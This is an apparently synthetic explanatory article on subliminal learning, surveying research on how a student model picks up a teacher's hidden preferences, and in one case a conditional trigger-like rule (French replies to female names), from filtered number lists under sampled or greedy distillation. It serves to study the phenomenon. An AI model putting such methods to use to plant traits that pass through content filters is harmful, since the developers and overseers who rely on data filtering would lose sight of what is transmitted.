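# Why hard distillation passes on a teacher's hidden preferences

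## Hard and soft distillation, and which was expected to pass on hidden traits

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers commonly use it to move a large model's abilities into a smaller, cheaper one. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data with no visible connection to that trait, a side effect they named subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained only on those lists develops the same preference (as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). "Preference" here means only the rate at which a model answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

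Researchers still disagree about how the lists pass on the trait without mentioning owls. Much of the disagreement is about what the student receives from the teacher at each training step.

### What a label contains

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, or one or more digits. Given the text so far (the prefix), the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

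$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and a lower one concentrates them on the top token. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has four tokens, "4", "7", "2" and "owl", and the teacher is partway through a list of numbers. Its logits are 3.91, 3.40, 2.94 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 50, 30, 19 and 1, which add up to 100, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. The student is the same model without the owl instruction, and its probabilities at this point are 0.50, 0.25, 0.249 and 0.001. The instruction has made "owl" ten times as probable, though still very improbable, and has moved some probability from "2" to "7". The second shift is an assumption, and why a real teacher would make such shifts is a large part of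 what needs explaining.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $C = -\sum_i t_i \log q_i$, where $t$ is the label and $q$ is the student's distribution. At temperature 1, the derivative of this loss with respect to the student's logit $i$ is $q_i - t_i$, so a training step pushes each logit in proportion to the label minus the student's probability. The label in soft distillation is the teacher's full distribution, while in hard distillation it is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token.

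| Label | "4" | "7" | "2" | "owl" | Push on the "owl" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | +0.009 |
| Sampled (one random draw, here "7") | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Greedy (the most likely token) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.001 |

The soft label contains the teacher's raised probability for "owl", and training on it raises the student's probability too. The sampled label is a single draw, here "7". Training on it sharply raises the student's probability for "7" and lowers it for every other token, including "owl". A different draw would have raised a different token. The greedy label is "4" every time, because "4" is the teacher's most likely token. It is also the most likely token for a teacher with no owl instruction, so the greedy label at this position contains no information about owls.

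*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds of training as losses over the same text. The hard loss is the average of $-\log q(y_t \mid s_t)$, where $y_t$ is the token the teacher wrote after prefix $s_t$ and $q$ is the student's probability. The soft loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token distributions after that prefix. This divergence measures how much the distributions differ, and it equals cross-entropy up to a term the student cannot change. Both losses use the same prefixes, so any difference in the outcome comes from the labels.

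### The number-sequence experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues used only open models. Like Blank and colleagues, they repeated the protocol on Qwen and on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, with nearly the same settings.

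The experimenters first give the teacher a system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before any conversation. The cat version begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time". It also names cats as the model's favourite animal and includes an instruction to let that love influence its answers. With this prompt in place, the experimenters send the teacher thousands of requests unrelated to animals, such as a request to continue the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers. Nief and colleagues count about 640,000 possible prompts of this kind.

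The filter then removes any completion that has the wrong format or contains anything besides numbers and separators. Blank and colleagues added a second pass, in which another language model flagged sequences with any conceivable link to cats, such as a 9 (for the nine lives) or 99 97 116 ("cat" in ASCII).

The student, a fresh copy of the original model without the cat prompt, then trains on 10,000 of the surviving prompts and completions for two or three epochs. This is hard distillation because the loss is cross-entropy on the tokens the teacher wrote. Both groups train the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small low-rank update to them. How much the use of LoRA matters is disputed.

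Finally the experimenters put 50 differently worded questions to the student, among them "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Nief and colleagues collect 100 answers to each and report the share that contain the target word. The untrained Qwen model already names some animals fairly often, so the raw share means little without a baseline. In their runs with a rank-8 LoRA update, the setting Cloud and colleagues used for open models, the shares moved as follows:

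| Target animal | Before training | After training on the matching teacher's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 22.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 10.9% |

Dolphins showed no effect at any rank. The random seed used to generate the teacher's dataset affected the result much more than the seed used to train the student, which suggests that some number lists pass on the trait better than others.

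Comparing a student only with the untrained model leaves open the possibility that fine-tuning on any ten thousand lists of numbers might change its answers about animals. A control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher tests for this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) count as transfer only the rise in the target animal's probability above such a control. Their models are much smaller (160 million parameters in the main case), and they give the teacher its preference by fine-tuning instead of a system prompt. Long training on numbers damaged general language ability in both groups of students, but only those trained on the biased teacher's numbers acquired the preference.

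However, the scoring is crude, and one-word tests can miss a good deal of transfer. Nief and colleagues note that students of a wolf-loving teacher often name the wolverine, which a search for the string "wolf" does not count. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found many students that answer "Qwen" when asked for a one-word favourite animal but mention the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests.

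### Why soft labels looked like the carrier

Research on distillation had long given reasons to expect soft labels to carry hidden information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) noted that even the very small probabilities in a teacher's output carry information. A classifier of handwritten digits might judge one image of a 2 a thousand times more likely to be a 3 than a 7, though neither probability exceeds one in a million, and do the reverse for another 2. Those ratios show which 2s look like 3s, which a bare label of "2" does not. In one test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still correctly classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after they adjusted a single bias term.

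Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, used random data, which has no pattern to generalise from, so a teacher can only memorise it. Students trained on soft labels for part of the data correctly answered items they had never seen, in some cases all of them.

Soft distillation has an even more direct route in language models because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it can expose a student to the teacher's probabilities for animal tokens even when the text contains no animals. One of their biased teachers placed tokens related to its preferred animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. When they removed 43 animal-name tokens from a loss that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, transfer fell sharply, though not to zero, so a large part of soft-label transfer depends on the animal words,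 at least in that setting.

Sampling and filtering should together block this route. In the four-token example, a teacher that samples at random writes "owl" at that position one time in a hundred, and the filter discards that completion. The remaining completions follow the distribution 0.505, 0.303, 0.192 and 0, so training on them slightly lowers the probability of "owl". It was therefore natural to expect that soft labels would pass on an animal preference and that sampled numbers would not.

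That expectation holds for some traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly initialised neural network, an arbitrary skill that no student could have learned beforehand. Students then trained on the teacher's unrelated word lists and its answers to general instructions. When the labels were the teacher's 32 highest probabilities, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. When the labels were sampled tokens, they explained none. The experimenters had masked digits and task words out of the soft labels too, so the advantage of soft labels cannot come from direct exposure to the answers. The student trained on sampled tokens did learn to reply in the right format, four integers, every time. Sampled tokens also passed on a more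 familiar skill, counting letters in a list of words, raising accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%.

Animal preferences pass through sampled numbers as well, and that is the result that broke the expectation.

### Two puzzles that are easy to merge

The trait can pass through the data whether the teacher chooses its tokens by random sampling or greedy decoding. Under random sampling, the teacher draws each token according to its probability. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, sample at temperature 1.0 and do not cut off unlikely tokens, so their data follow the teacher's distribution exactly before filtering. Under greedy decoding, the teacher always chooses its most likely token, the argmax, so the same prompt yields the same list every time. Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero.

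With random sampling, the puzzle is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues note that the expected value of a sampled one-hot label is exactly the teacher's distribution. Over enough draws, "7" turns up 30% of the time in the example and "2" only 19%, so the data contain the teacher's tilt towards "7", along with a lot of noise. The filter removes "owl" but leaves that tilt in place, so information about the biased teacher still reaches the student. It remains unclear why a small tilt among numbers should produce a preference for an animal.

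Greedy decoding removes both the noise and the proportions from the data. In the example, the label is "4" whether or not the teacher has the owl instruction, and no number of repetitions would reveal the underlying 0.30 and 0.19. A biased teacher's list can differ from an unbiased one's only once the instruction changes which token is most likely. An explanation that relies on the student averaging over random draws may therefore work for sampled data but not for greedy data. However, greedy data retain overall counts, and across 10,000 different prompts a biased teacher may still write some numbers more often than an unbiased one would, so greedy decoding alone does not rule out an explanation based on token frequencies.

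In both cases, it is also unclear how data with no relevant meaning can transmit a meaningful trait, which Blank and colleagues call the "central mystery" of the subject. Nief and colleagues observe that a student could meet its training objective by memorising the teacher's distribution of digits. The loss does not require the student's answers about animals to change.

### The competing explanations

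Several proposals are now in circulation. Some concern what in the data carries the trait, others what happens inside the student.

- Logit leakage: many randomly sampled tokens together let the student recover the teacher's underlying probabilities.
- Token entanglement, which Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025: as Hadley and Gultepe restate it, the model's output layer ties "owl" to certain numbers, such as 087, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other.
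- The frequency-based account, of which token entanglement is one version: the trait lies in how often particular tokens appear in the data.
- The position-based account, from Schrodi and colleagues: in the restatement by Blank and colleagues, the signal sits at a sparse set of divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens.
- Steering-vector distillation, the proposal of Blank and colleagues: the system prompt acts on the teacher much like a fixed direction added to its internal activations, and training on the teacher's outputs installs a similar direction in the student.
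- Trait-direction drift, from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*: the teacher's responses are on average slightly more probable under the biased prompt than under neutral ones, and these small preference gaps add up over training.
- Shared initialisation, the theoretical account of Cloud and colleagues as Tang and colleagues restate it: when the student starts from the teacher's own initial weights, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions.
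- Non-semantic structure, the hypothesis of Hadley and Gultepe: accidental connections in the weights, which teacher and student have in common, turn the bias into a shift among numbers and back again.
- The training method: Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, while Feng and colleagues suggest that any constraint favouring simple updates can strengthen it.

Several of these accounts could be true together. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) treats most of them as claims about which carrier a given experimental set-up activates, and expects the carrier to vary with the set-up and the trait. But an experiment can distinguish between the frequency-based and position-based accounts by testing whether lists with the teacher's token frequencies, but none of its order or context, are enough to pass the trait on.

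## Sampled tokens as a noisy copy of the teacher's probabilities

According to the logit leakage hypothesis, hard distillation works for the same reason as soft distillation but needs more data. Zur, Loftus and colleagues based the idea, in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), on Behrens and Zdeborová's finding that soft labels can pass on memorised answers the student never saw. They argued that a student could also recover such answers from enough labels sampled from the teacher's probabilities, though not from greedy labels. They suggested that sampling about 30,000 examples "leaks" the owl-loving teacher's logits to the student in the same way.

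### The average of many draws

After a given prefix, a sampling teacher writes token $k$ with probability $p_k$. Let $e_k$ be the one-hot, or hard, label for that token. Over many draws $y$, the average label is

$$\mathbb{E}[e_y] = \sum_k p_k\, e_k = p$$

which is exactly the soft label. For a single sampled token, the push on the student's logits (the label minus the student's probabilities $q$) splits in two:

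$$e_y - q = (p - q) + (e_y - p)$$

The first bracket is the push from the soft label. The second is the error from replacing the whole distribution with one draw, and it averages to zero. In the four-token example, the teacher drew "7", and the push on the "owl" logit was −0.001, which is the soft-label push of +0.009 plus an error of −0.010. One draw in a hundred is "owl", which pushes the "owl" logit by +0.999, and the average push over all hundred draws is +0.009.

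Multiplying the push on the logits by $J^\top$ gives the push on the weights, where $J$ is the matrix of how much each logit changes with each weight. $J$ depends on the prefix and the student but not on the token drawn, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the hard-label gradient is also the soft-label gradient plus noise with an average of zero.

This result still holds after filtering, but in a weaker form. Once the filter has deleted the lists that contain "owl", the average push in the example is about +0.05 on "7" and −0.06 on "2", so the student picks up only the shift in the teacher's relative probabilities for the numbers.

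Real datasets rarely contain the same prefix twice, so the student never gets enough samples to estimate the teacher's distribution after any one prefix. The sampling errors still cancel across different prefixes, as they do across repeated samples after the same one, because the same weights produce all of the student's predictions.

The smaller the tilt in the teacher's probabilities, the more draws it takes to distinguish it from sampling noise. Suppose the owl instruction raises one number from 0.10% to 0.13% of the numbers the teacher writes. In 100,000 draws, or roughly 10,000 lists of ten numbers, it will appear about 130 times instead of 100. The standard error of a count that averages 100 is about 10, so the excess is three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. In 10,000 draws, the number would appear about 13 times instead of 10, a difference of less than one standard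 error. The excess grows in proportion to the number of draws, but the standard error grows only in proportion to its square root, so a hundred times as many draws makes the excess ten times as large relative to the standard error.

Many small shifts in probability can together provide strong evidence of a bias, even when none is detectable alone. Suppose there are a thousand equally common numbers, and the instruction makes half of them 3% more frequent and the other half 3% less. In 100,000 draws, each shift amounts to 0.3 standard errors, which is too little to detect. Yet each draw adds on average about 0.00045 to the log-likelihood ratio between the biased and unbiased teachers, which comes to 45 over the whole dataset, or odds of $e^{45}$ to one. The data therefore contain enough information to distinguish the two teachers, but this doesn't show whether gradient descent extracts it.

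### Recovering a known vector from number lists

Published demonstrations of subliminal learning use tens of thousands of examples, and Chen and colleagues set out to explain why. A small dataset may contain too little information to identify the trait, or it may contain enough but noise in the sampled labels obscures it. Training on soft labels for the same text can distinguish these explanations, because soft labels remove only the noise.

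Questions about favourite animals don't measure how much of the trait a student has recovered. The experiment therefore used a set-up from Morgulis and Hewitt in which the trait is a steering vector that is known exactly. All the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were frozen, and a vector $\Delta_T$ was fitted to 50 questions and answers so that adding it to the activations in nearly every layer makes the model name a particular animal (cat, dog, eagle, lion or raven). The vector was kept short so that the model's response to it would be close to linear. With the vector added, the teacher wrote number lists at temperature 1, sampling from its full distribution over tokens.

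The student was the same frozen model with its own vector, $\Delta_S$, which started at zero and was the only parameter trained. The score is the cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's vectors, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal.

The first result seems to rule out noise. At the start of training, with plenty of data, the hard-label and soft-label gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, so the noise had apparently averaged away. Both were also poorly aligned with $\Delta_T$, so a student that took one step along either would have learned little about the animal.

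Over many steps, the student recovered the teacher's vector almost perfectly from a few hundred number lists when trained on soft labels, so that number of lists contains enough information to identify the trait. It remained well short of that recovery when trained on hard labels, even with tens of thousands of lists.

The explanation that Chen and colleagues give turns on the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a small movement of the vector in each direction changes the model's next-number probabilities. Adding $\Delta_T$ changes the logits by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ now records how the logits respond to the vector. The softmax turns that into a change in probabilities of $\Lambda J\Delta_T$, where $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The gradient multiplies this by $J^\top$, and averaging over prefixes gives

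$$\text{first soft-label step} \;\propto\; F\Delta_T, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}[J^\top \Lambda J]$$

So the first step points towards $F\Delta_T$, a distorted version of $\Delta_T$ in which the directions that strongly affect number-writing (the steep ones) dominate and those that barely affect it (the flat ones) almost vanish. More data makes the estimate of $F\Delta_T$ more precise but does not remove the distortion.

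After $k$ training steps with soft labels, a student has recovered a share $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$ of the teacher's component in a given direction, where $\lambda$ is the direction's steepness and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With further training, this share approaches 1 in every direction that has any steepness, faster in steeper ones. With hard labels, further training also magnifies the label noise. In a fully trained student, the noise in a given direction has a variance of about $1/(N\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of training tokens, so it is largest in the flattest directions.

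An invented example with two directions shows why the noise has no visible effect at first but later determines the result. One direction is a hundred times as steep as the other, and the teacher's vector has a component of 1 in each.

| | Steep direction (λ = 1) | Flat direction (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal in the first gradient | 1 | 0.01 |
| Typical noise in the first gradient, 100 tokens | 0.1 | 0.01 |
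| Signal after full training | 1 | 1 |
| Typical noise after full training, 100 tokens | 0.1 | 1 |
| Typical noise after full training, 10,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With 100 tokens, the noise in the flat direction starts out as large as the signal. But both are much smaller than the steep component, so the cosine between the hard and soft gradients is still above 0.999. Training then enlarges the signal and noise in the flat direction a hundredfold, and half of what the student has learned about the teacher's vector is unreliable.

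A student trained on hard labels should therefore stop early, before it fits the noise, and more data should let it train for longer. In the two-direction case, with a learning rate of 0.5, the best stopping point is about 140 updates with 100 tokens and about 920 with 10,000. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen with the cat vector. With 500 number lists, the student was closest to the teacher after 100 updates. By update 1,000, its squared error was 2.756 times the squared length of the teacher's vector. A student that has learned nothing scores 1 on this scale, so the trained student was further from the teacher than when it started. Each doubling of the data moved the best stopping point later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 updates.

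Other checks also support the model. Partly inverting the Fisher matrix by hand made a single hard-label step much better aligned with the teacher for all five animals, though the strength of the correction was chosen using knowledge of the answer. In a 10,000-step run on soft labels from 500 lists, the student recovered the steep directions first, and by the end it had recovered 99% of the steepest group and 77% of the flattest. The vector it learned had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the one the theory predicts.

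For the same total number of lists, drawing repeatedly from a fixed pool of 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts. This is perhaps the most telling check, and the result fits noise in the labels, because any fresh draw should then help equally. If the student had instead lacked information about how the trait appears in different contexts, new prompts should have helped more.

This is good evidence that sampled labels work as a noisy version of soft ones, at least when the trait is a single short vector and the student can learn only such a vector. Chen and colleagues caution that a system prompt may change the teacher in more complicated ways, and that LoRA and full fine-tuning give the student many more directions to move in. They leave open whether the same noise explains how much data those cases need.

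An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests that the gap in data requirements is not limited to steering vectors. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. They then trained students on number lists the teacher had generated, which contained neither names nor French. With the teacher's probabilities as labels, 90,000 lists were enough for students to answer in French on 23.5% of prompts with the female names used in the teacher's training, and never on prompts with male names or no names. The labels covered only the 29 tokens that occur in valid number lists, so no French word could have leaked directly, and the students learned the whole rule from the relative probabilities of digits and separators.

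With sampled tokens, the dataset had 4.5 million lists, fifty times as many. The student first replied in French to a prompt with a female name after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of doing so peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% two checkpoints later. One would expect this from a faint signal in heavy noise, and the late decline resembles the overtraining that Chen and colleagues describe. The comparison is not clean, however, because the sampled-token run also used a different kind of teacher, steered by a vector instead of fine-tuned, and a different LoRA configuration for the student.

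### What soft labels leak directly

Besides passing through the numbers, a preference can pass directly through the teacher's probability for the animal, and any comparison between soft and hard distillation has to account for this. Tang and colleagues measured how much of the transfer depends on this direct route.

The experimenters fine-tuned a small Pythia model on synthetic documents that mention in passing how beloved bears are. This raised its average probability for "bear" on prompts about favourite animals from 0.1% to 27.6%. Students then learned from this teacher by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. Each student continued fragments of ordinary documents, and the experimenters discarded any fragments or continuations that mentioned the animal. Training then moved the student's next-token distribution towards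 the teacher's. Control students learned from a teacher fine-tuned on documents without animals.

As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a few hundred distinct texts were enough. When reused many times, they produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. This agreement is more persuasive because the two experiments otherwise have little in common: one recovers a vector from number lists, and the other raises the probability of "bear" through ordinary prose.

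Tang and colleagues then cut the labels down to the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position. Transfer was strongest with only 5 to 30 tokens and weaker with all 50,304, even though "bear" is seldom among the likeliest continuations of a text about something else. The form of the loss may be part of the reason. It keeps the teacher's original probabilities for the retained tokens but trains the student as though no others existed. The loss is lowest when the student gives each retained token its teacher probability divided by the total that was retained. Truncation therefore raises the student's target for the animal's name wherever that name is among the retained tokens. For example, if the top ten tokens together hold half the probability and "bear" is among them at 2%, the student's target for "bear" is 4%.

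Removing the animal names from this loss sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none remained when a 160-million-parameter teacher trained a 410-million-parameter student.

The remainder is harder to interpret because the tokenizer splits some forms, such as "Bears" without a space in front, into two tokens, and these stayed in the loss. Tang and colleagues say that other tokens close in meaning to the animals may also have remained. Still, transfer between models of different sizes nearly disappeared, which suggests that much of what soft labels usually pass on is the animal word itself. Filtered number lists cannot pass on the word in that way, whether or not the teacher samples, so the more relevant comparison for hard distillation is soft labels restricted to number tokens, as in the French experiment.

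### Where greedy decoding breaks the argument

Everything above depends on the teacher drawing its tokens at random. Under greedy decoding, the average label after a given prefix is $e_g$ rather than $p$, where $g$ is the teacher's top token. The error $e_g - p$ does not average to zero, so we can no longer treat hard labels as noisy copies of soft ones.

Suppose a teacher's bias raises a number's probability from 0.10% to 0.13% at every position. The number is still never the most likely token, so it appears in neither the biased nor the unbiased teacher's greedy lists, however long they are. Those lists can differ only through divergence tokens. Madl describes greedy decoding as the "leakage-free condition" in the work of Schrodi and colleagues. If logit leakage were the whole explanation, a teacher decoded greedily should pass on none of its hidden preferences.

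A weaker version of the leakage account might still hold for greedy data. At some prefixes, the teacher's two most likely tokens are almost tied, so even a slight tilt decides which one it writes. Over thousands of prefixes, a larger tilt will change more of these choices. Greedy data can therefore still contain some graded information about the teacher's probabilities, with variation across prefixes replacing random sampling as its source. But this information comes entirely from positions where the top choice has changed. Rare tokens contribute nothing, and the derivation above does not show that the student will recover the teacher's distribution.

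Zur and colleagues tested a case between random sampling and greedy decoding by letting the teacher sample only from tokens above a fixed probability. With a 5% threshold, the success rate for the owl preference in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that low-probability tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. The result is compatible with logit leakage, because a truncated sampler still draws the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. But it suggests that the rare tokens, for which leakage needs so much data, are not the only ones that carry the preference.

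Madl found that greedy labels, which keep only the teacher's top token, passed on a preference almost as well as soft labels. The teachers were Pythia-410M models fine-tuned to favour one word, and the students trained on random-token text with that word left out of the loss. The students' average probability for the omitted word across six traits rose to 0.55 with soft labels and 0.51 with greedy labels. Madl concludes that the trait lies in which tokens rank highest, not in the lower probabilities that soft labels add.

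Those teachers had a strong bias, which probably changes many more top choices than a system prompt about owls does. Madl also tried number lists, the setting closest to the original experiment, with a favourite digit as the trait. The effect was much smaller there, with the student's probability for the digit rising from 0.00015 to 0.017. Random sampling gave no visible advantage, since the student reached the same average with greedy labels as with lists that the teacher had generated.

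Nief and colleagues generated number lists from prompted Qwen teachers at a range of temperatures and trained students at several LoRA ranks on each. No single temperature was best. The preference for cats passed on most strongly with greedy sampling, where the teacher always wrote its most likely token, but the preference for eagles passed on better at higher temperatures.

The cat result seems to conflict with logit leakage, which predicts that greedy data should transfer the preference least. The proposed explanation is that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher is at the digits where its bias changes its predictions. If the bias makes the teacher strongly favour a different digit, greedy decoding writes that digit every time. If the teacher spreads its probability over several digits, greedy decoding discards the spread, while random sampling carries some of it into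 the data. At a very high temperature, all digits become almost equally likely and no signal is left.

Greedy data can carry a bias more strongly than sampled data. Suppose a cat-loving teacher gives "4" a probability of 0.55 and "6" a probability of 0.45, and an unbiased teacher has them the other way round. In random samples, the two teachers' shares of "4" differ by ten percentage points on average, and it takes a hundred draws for that difference to reach two standard errors. Greedy decoding always gives "4" for the first teacher and "6" for the second, so the student gets an exaggerated version of the bias with no noise. If the bias had instead moved some probability from the third most likely digit to the second, greedy labels would contain none of it.

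Temperature also complicates the leakage account, because the average label equals the teacher's distribution only at a temperature of 1. If the teacher is 30% more likely to write one digit than another at temperature 1, it is only about 14% more likely to at temperature 2, though it also writes its less likely digits more often. The eagle result fits the idea that sampling reveals probabilities that greedy decoding hides, but the derivation does not predict that temperatures well above 1 should help.

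Nief and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, the cat-loving teacher should be more confident than the eagle-loving one at the digits where each departs from the unbiased model, but they did not report that comparison. The data-generation seed also strongly affects the results, so small differences between temperatures are hard to trust. But the cat preference did pass through greedy lists, which averaging over random draws cannot explain.

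## The trait in how often particular tokens appear

According to the frequency-based account, the trait is carried by overall token counts, which can differ between teachers even under greedy decoding. Zur and colleagues proposed that this happens because particular numbers are entangled with particular animals, meaning that their probabilities rise together. They had randomly sampled lists in mind, but such a link could also change which of two nearly tied numbers a teacher outputs under greedy decoding.

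### From "owl" to "087" and back

Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into one vector, the hidden state $h$. The model's last layer, called the output layer or unembedding, holds a vector $u_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product $z_i = u_i \cdot h$. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, but its hidden state has only 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space, so the model cannot adjust every token's logit independently. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

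Suppose the owl instruction moves the hidden state by $\delta$. Every logit then changes by $u_i \cdot \delta$, and the odds of writing 087 rather than, say, 145 change by a factor of

$$e^{(u_{087} - u_{145}) \cdot \delta}$$

If $\delta$ points towards "owl", and the vector for 087 leans slightly the same way, 087 gains on the other numbers. Zur and colleagues build their account on this in three steps:

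1. A teacher instructed to love owls gives "owl" a higher probability at every later token, even while it writes numbers.
2. The numbers entangled with "owl", such as 087, become more probable too, so they appear more often in the lists.
3. Training on the lists raises the student's probability for 087, and "owl" rises with it.

Filtering out every mention of owls would not break this chain, because 087 looks like any other number.

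### Evidence from prompts and token counts

To find an animal's entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love the animal, asked for its favourite, and looked for the most probable number among the possible answers. For owls this was 087, though its probability was very low. They then used a system prompt to tell the model to love the number 087, and "owl", which had a probability of 1% without the prompt, became one of the five most likely answers. With the prompt "You love the number 23", the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

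This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for training on number lists in the original experiments. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions, which Zur and colleagues took as a sign that the same links drive both effects. The overlap could also have a more ordinary cause, such as how readily the model already named each animal.

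The token counts are better evidence. In the number lists from the original experiments, for most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's dataset than in the others, often enough to identify which animal a dataset came from. This identification failed for elephants and some other animals, mostly ones whose preference also passes on poorly through training. Zur and colleagues chose the numbers using one question and then found them in answers to a very different one, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But a teacher's bias may change its lists in many ways at once, and the counts don't show which of these changes the student learns from.

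If rare numbers like 087 carry the preference, a teacher that never writes unlikely tokens should not pass it on. Zur and colleagues tested this with a 5% probability threshold, which roughly halved the success rate for owls. Because a substantial effect remained even though the threshold should have removed most of the rare numbers, they concluded that either some entangled tokens are more probable than expected or another mechanism is also at work.

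Even the drop is weaker evidence for entanglement than it looks, because the threshold removes all rare tokens, not just the entangled ones. A fairer test would remove only the entangled tokens. According to Madl's restatement, Schrodi and colleagues did this, and the student still picked up the preference.

### How much overlap the bottleneck forces

The bottleneck prevents 128,000 vectors from all being perpendicular, but it leaves plenty of room for them to be nearly perpendicular. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, notes that language models seem to store some concepts as nearly perpendicular vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Llama has 1,110 tokens for numbers of up to three digits, and if the vectors were random, the closest of these to "owl" would have a cosine similarity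 of about 0.05. Lack of space therefore does not require a strong link between "owl" and 087, so any such link would have to come from how training arranged the vectors.

Small overlaps between vectors could still matter. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and random directions, and the owl instruction moves the hidden state towards "owl" far enough to raise its logit by 5. The number whose vector is closest to that of "owl" then has its logit raised by about 0.26, which might take it from 0.10% of the numbers written to 0.13%. An increase of that size can be detected in a large dataset. The effect in the other direction is much weaker. Suppose a student raises the number's logit by 0.26 by moving its own hidden state towards that number. This raises the logit of "owl" by only 0.013, which makes "owl" about 1% more probable than before.

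All the numbers together would pass on far more of the preference than any one alone. A student that reproduced the small shifts in all 1,110 number logits would recover the part of the teacher's movement that lies in the dimensions spanned by the number tokens' vectors. On average, that is 1,110/4,096, or 27%, of the movement, enough to make "owl" nearly four times as probable. This assumes noiseless data and enough training to fit every shift, but it suggests that entanglement is more plausible as a faint pattern across many numbers than as a specific link between owls and 087.

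The same calculation gives a much smaller effect for Qwen. Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 087 is three tokens and every number is built from the same ten tokens. Ten random vectors in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions would recover about 0.3% of the movement, which would barely change the probability of "owl". But number lists do pass on animal preferences in Qwen, so either its digit vectors overlap with animal vectors far more than expected by chance, or something other than the output layer links numbers to animals.

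Measuring the cosine between the output vectors for "owl" and a number would not settle the question. Nielsen and Grivas prove in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that, for any two output vectors, there is another model that gives the same output probabilities for every input but has a different cosine between the corresponding vectors. For example, adding the same vector $c$ to every $u_i$ changes every logit by $c \cdot h$. The softmax cancels this shift, so the probabilities stay the same while the cosines change.

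### From the animal to the numbers

There is good evidence for the first step of the account, that telling a model to love an animal makes it more likely to write the animal's name when it continues a list of numbers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to love one of eight rare animals and asked them to continue number lists, but blocked every digit. In both models, all eight names appeared more often than with a neutral teacher. For example, "snail" made up 1.9% of the items in the snail teacher's lists.

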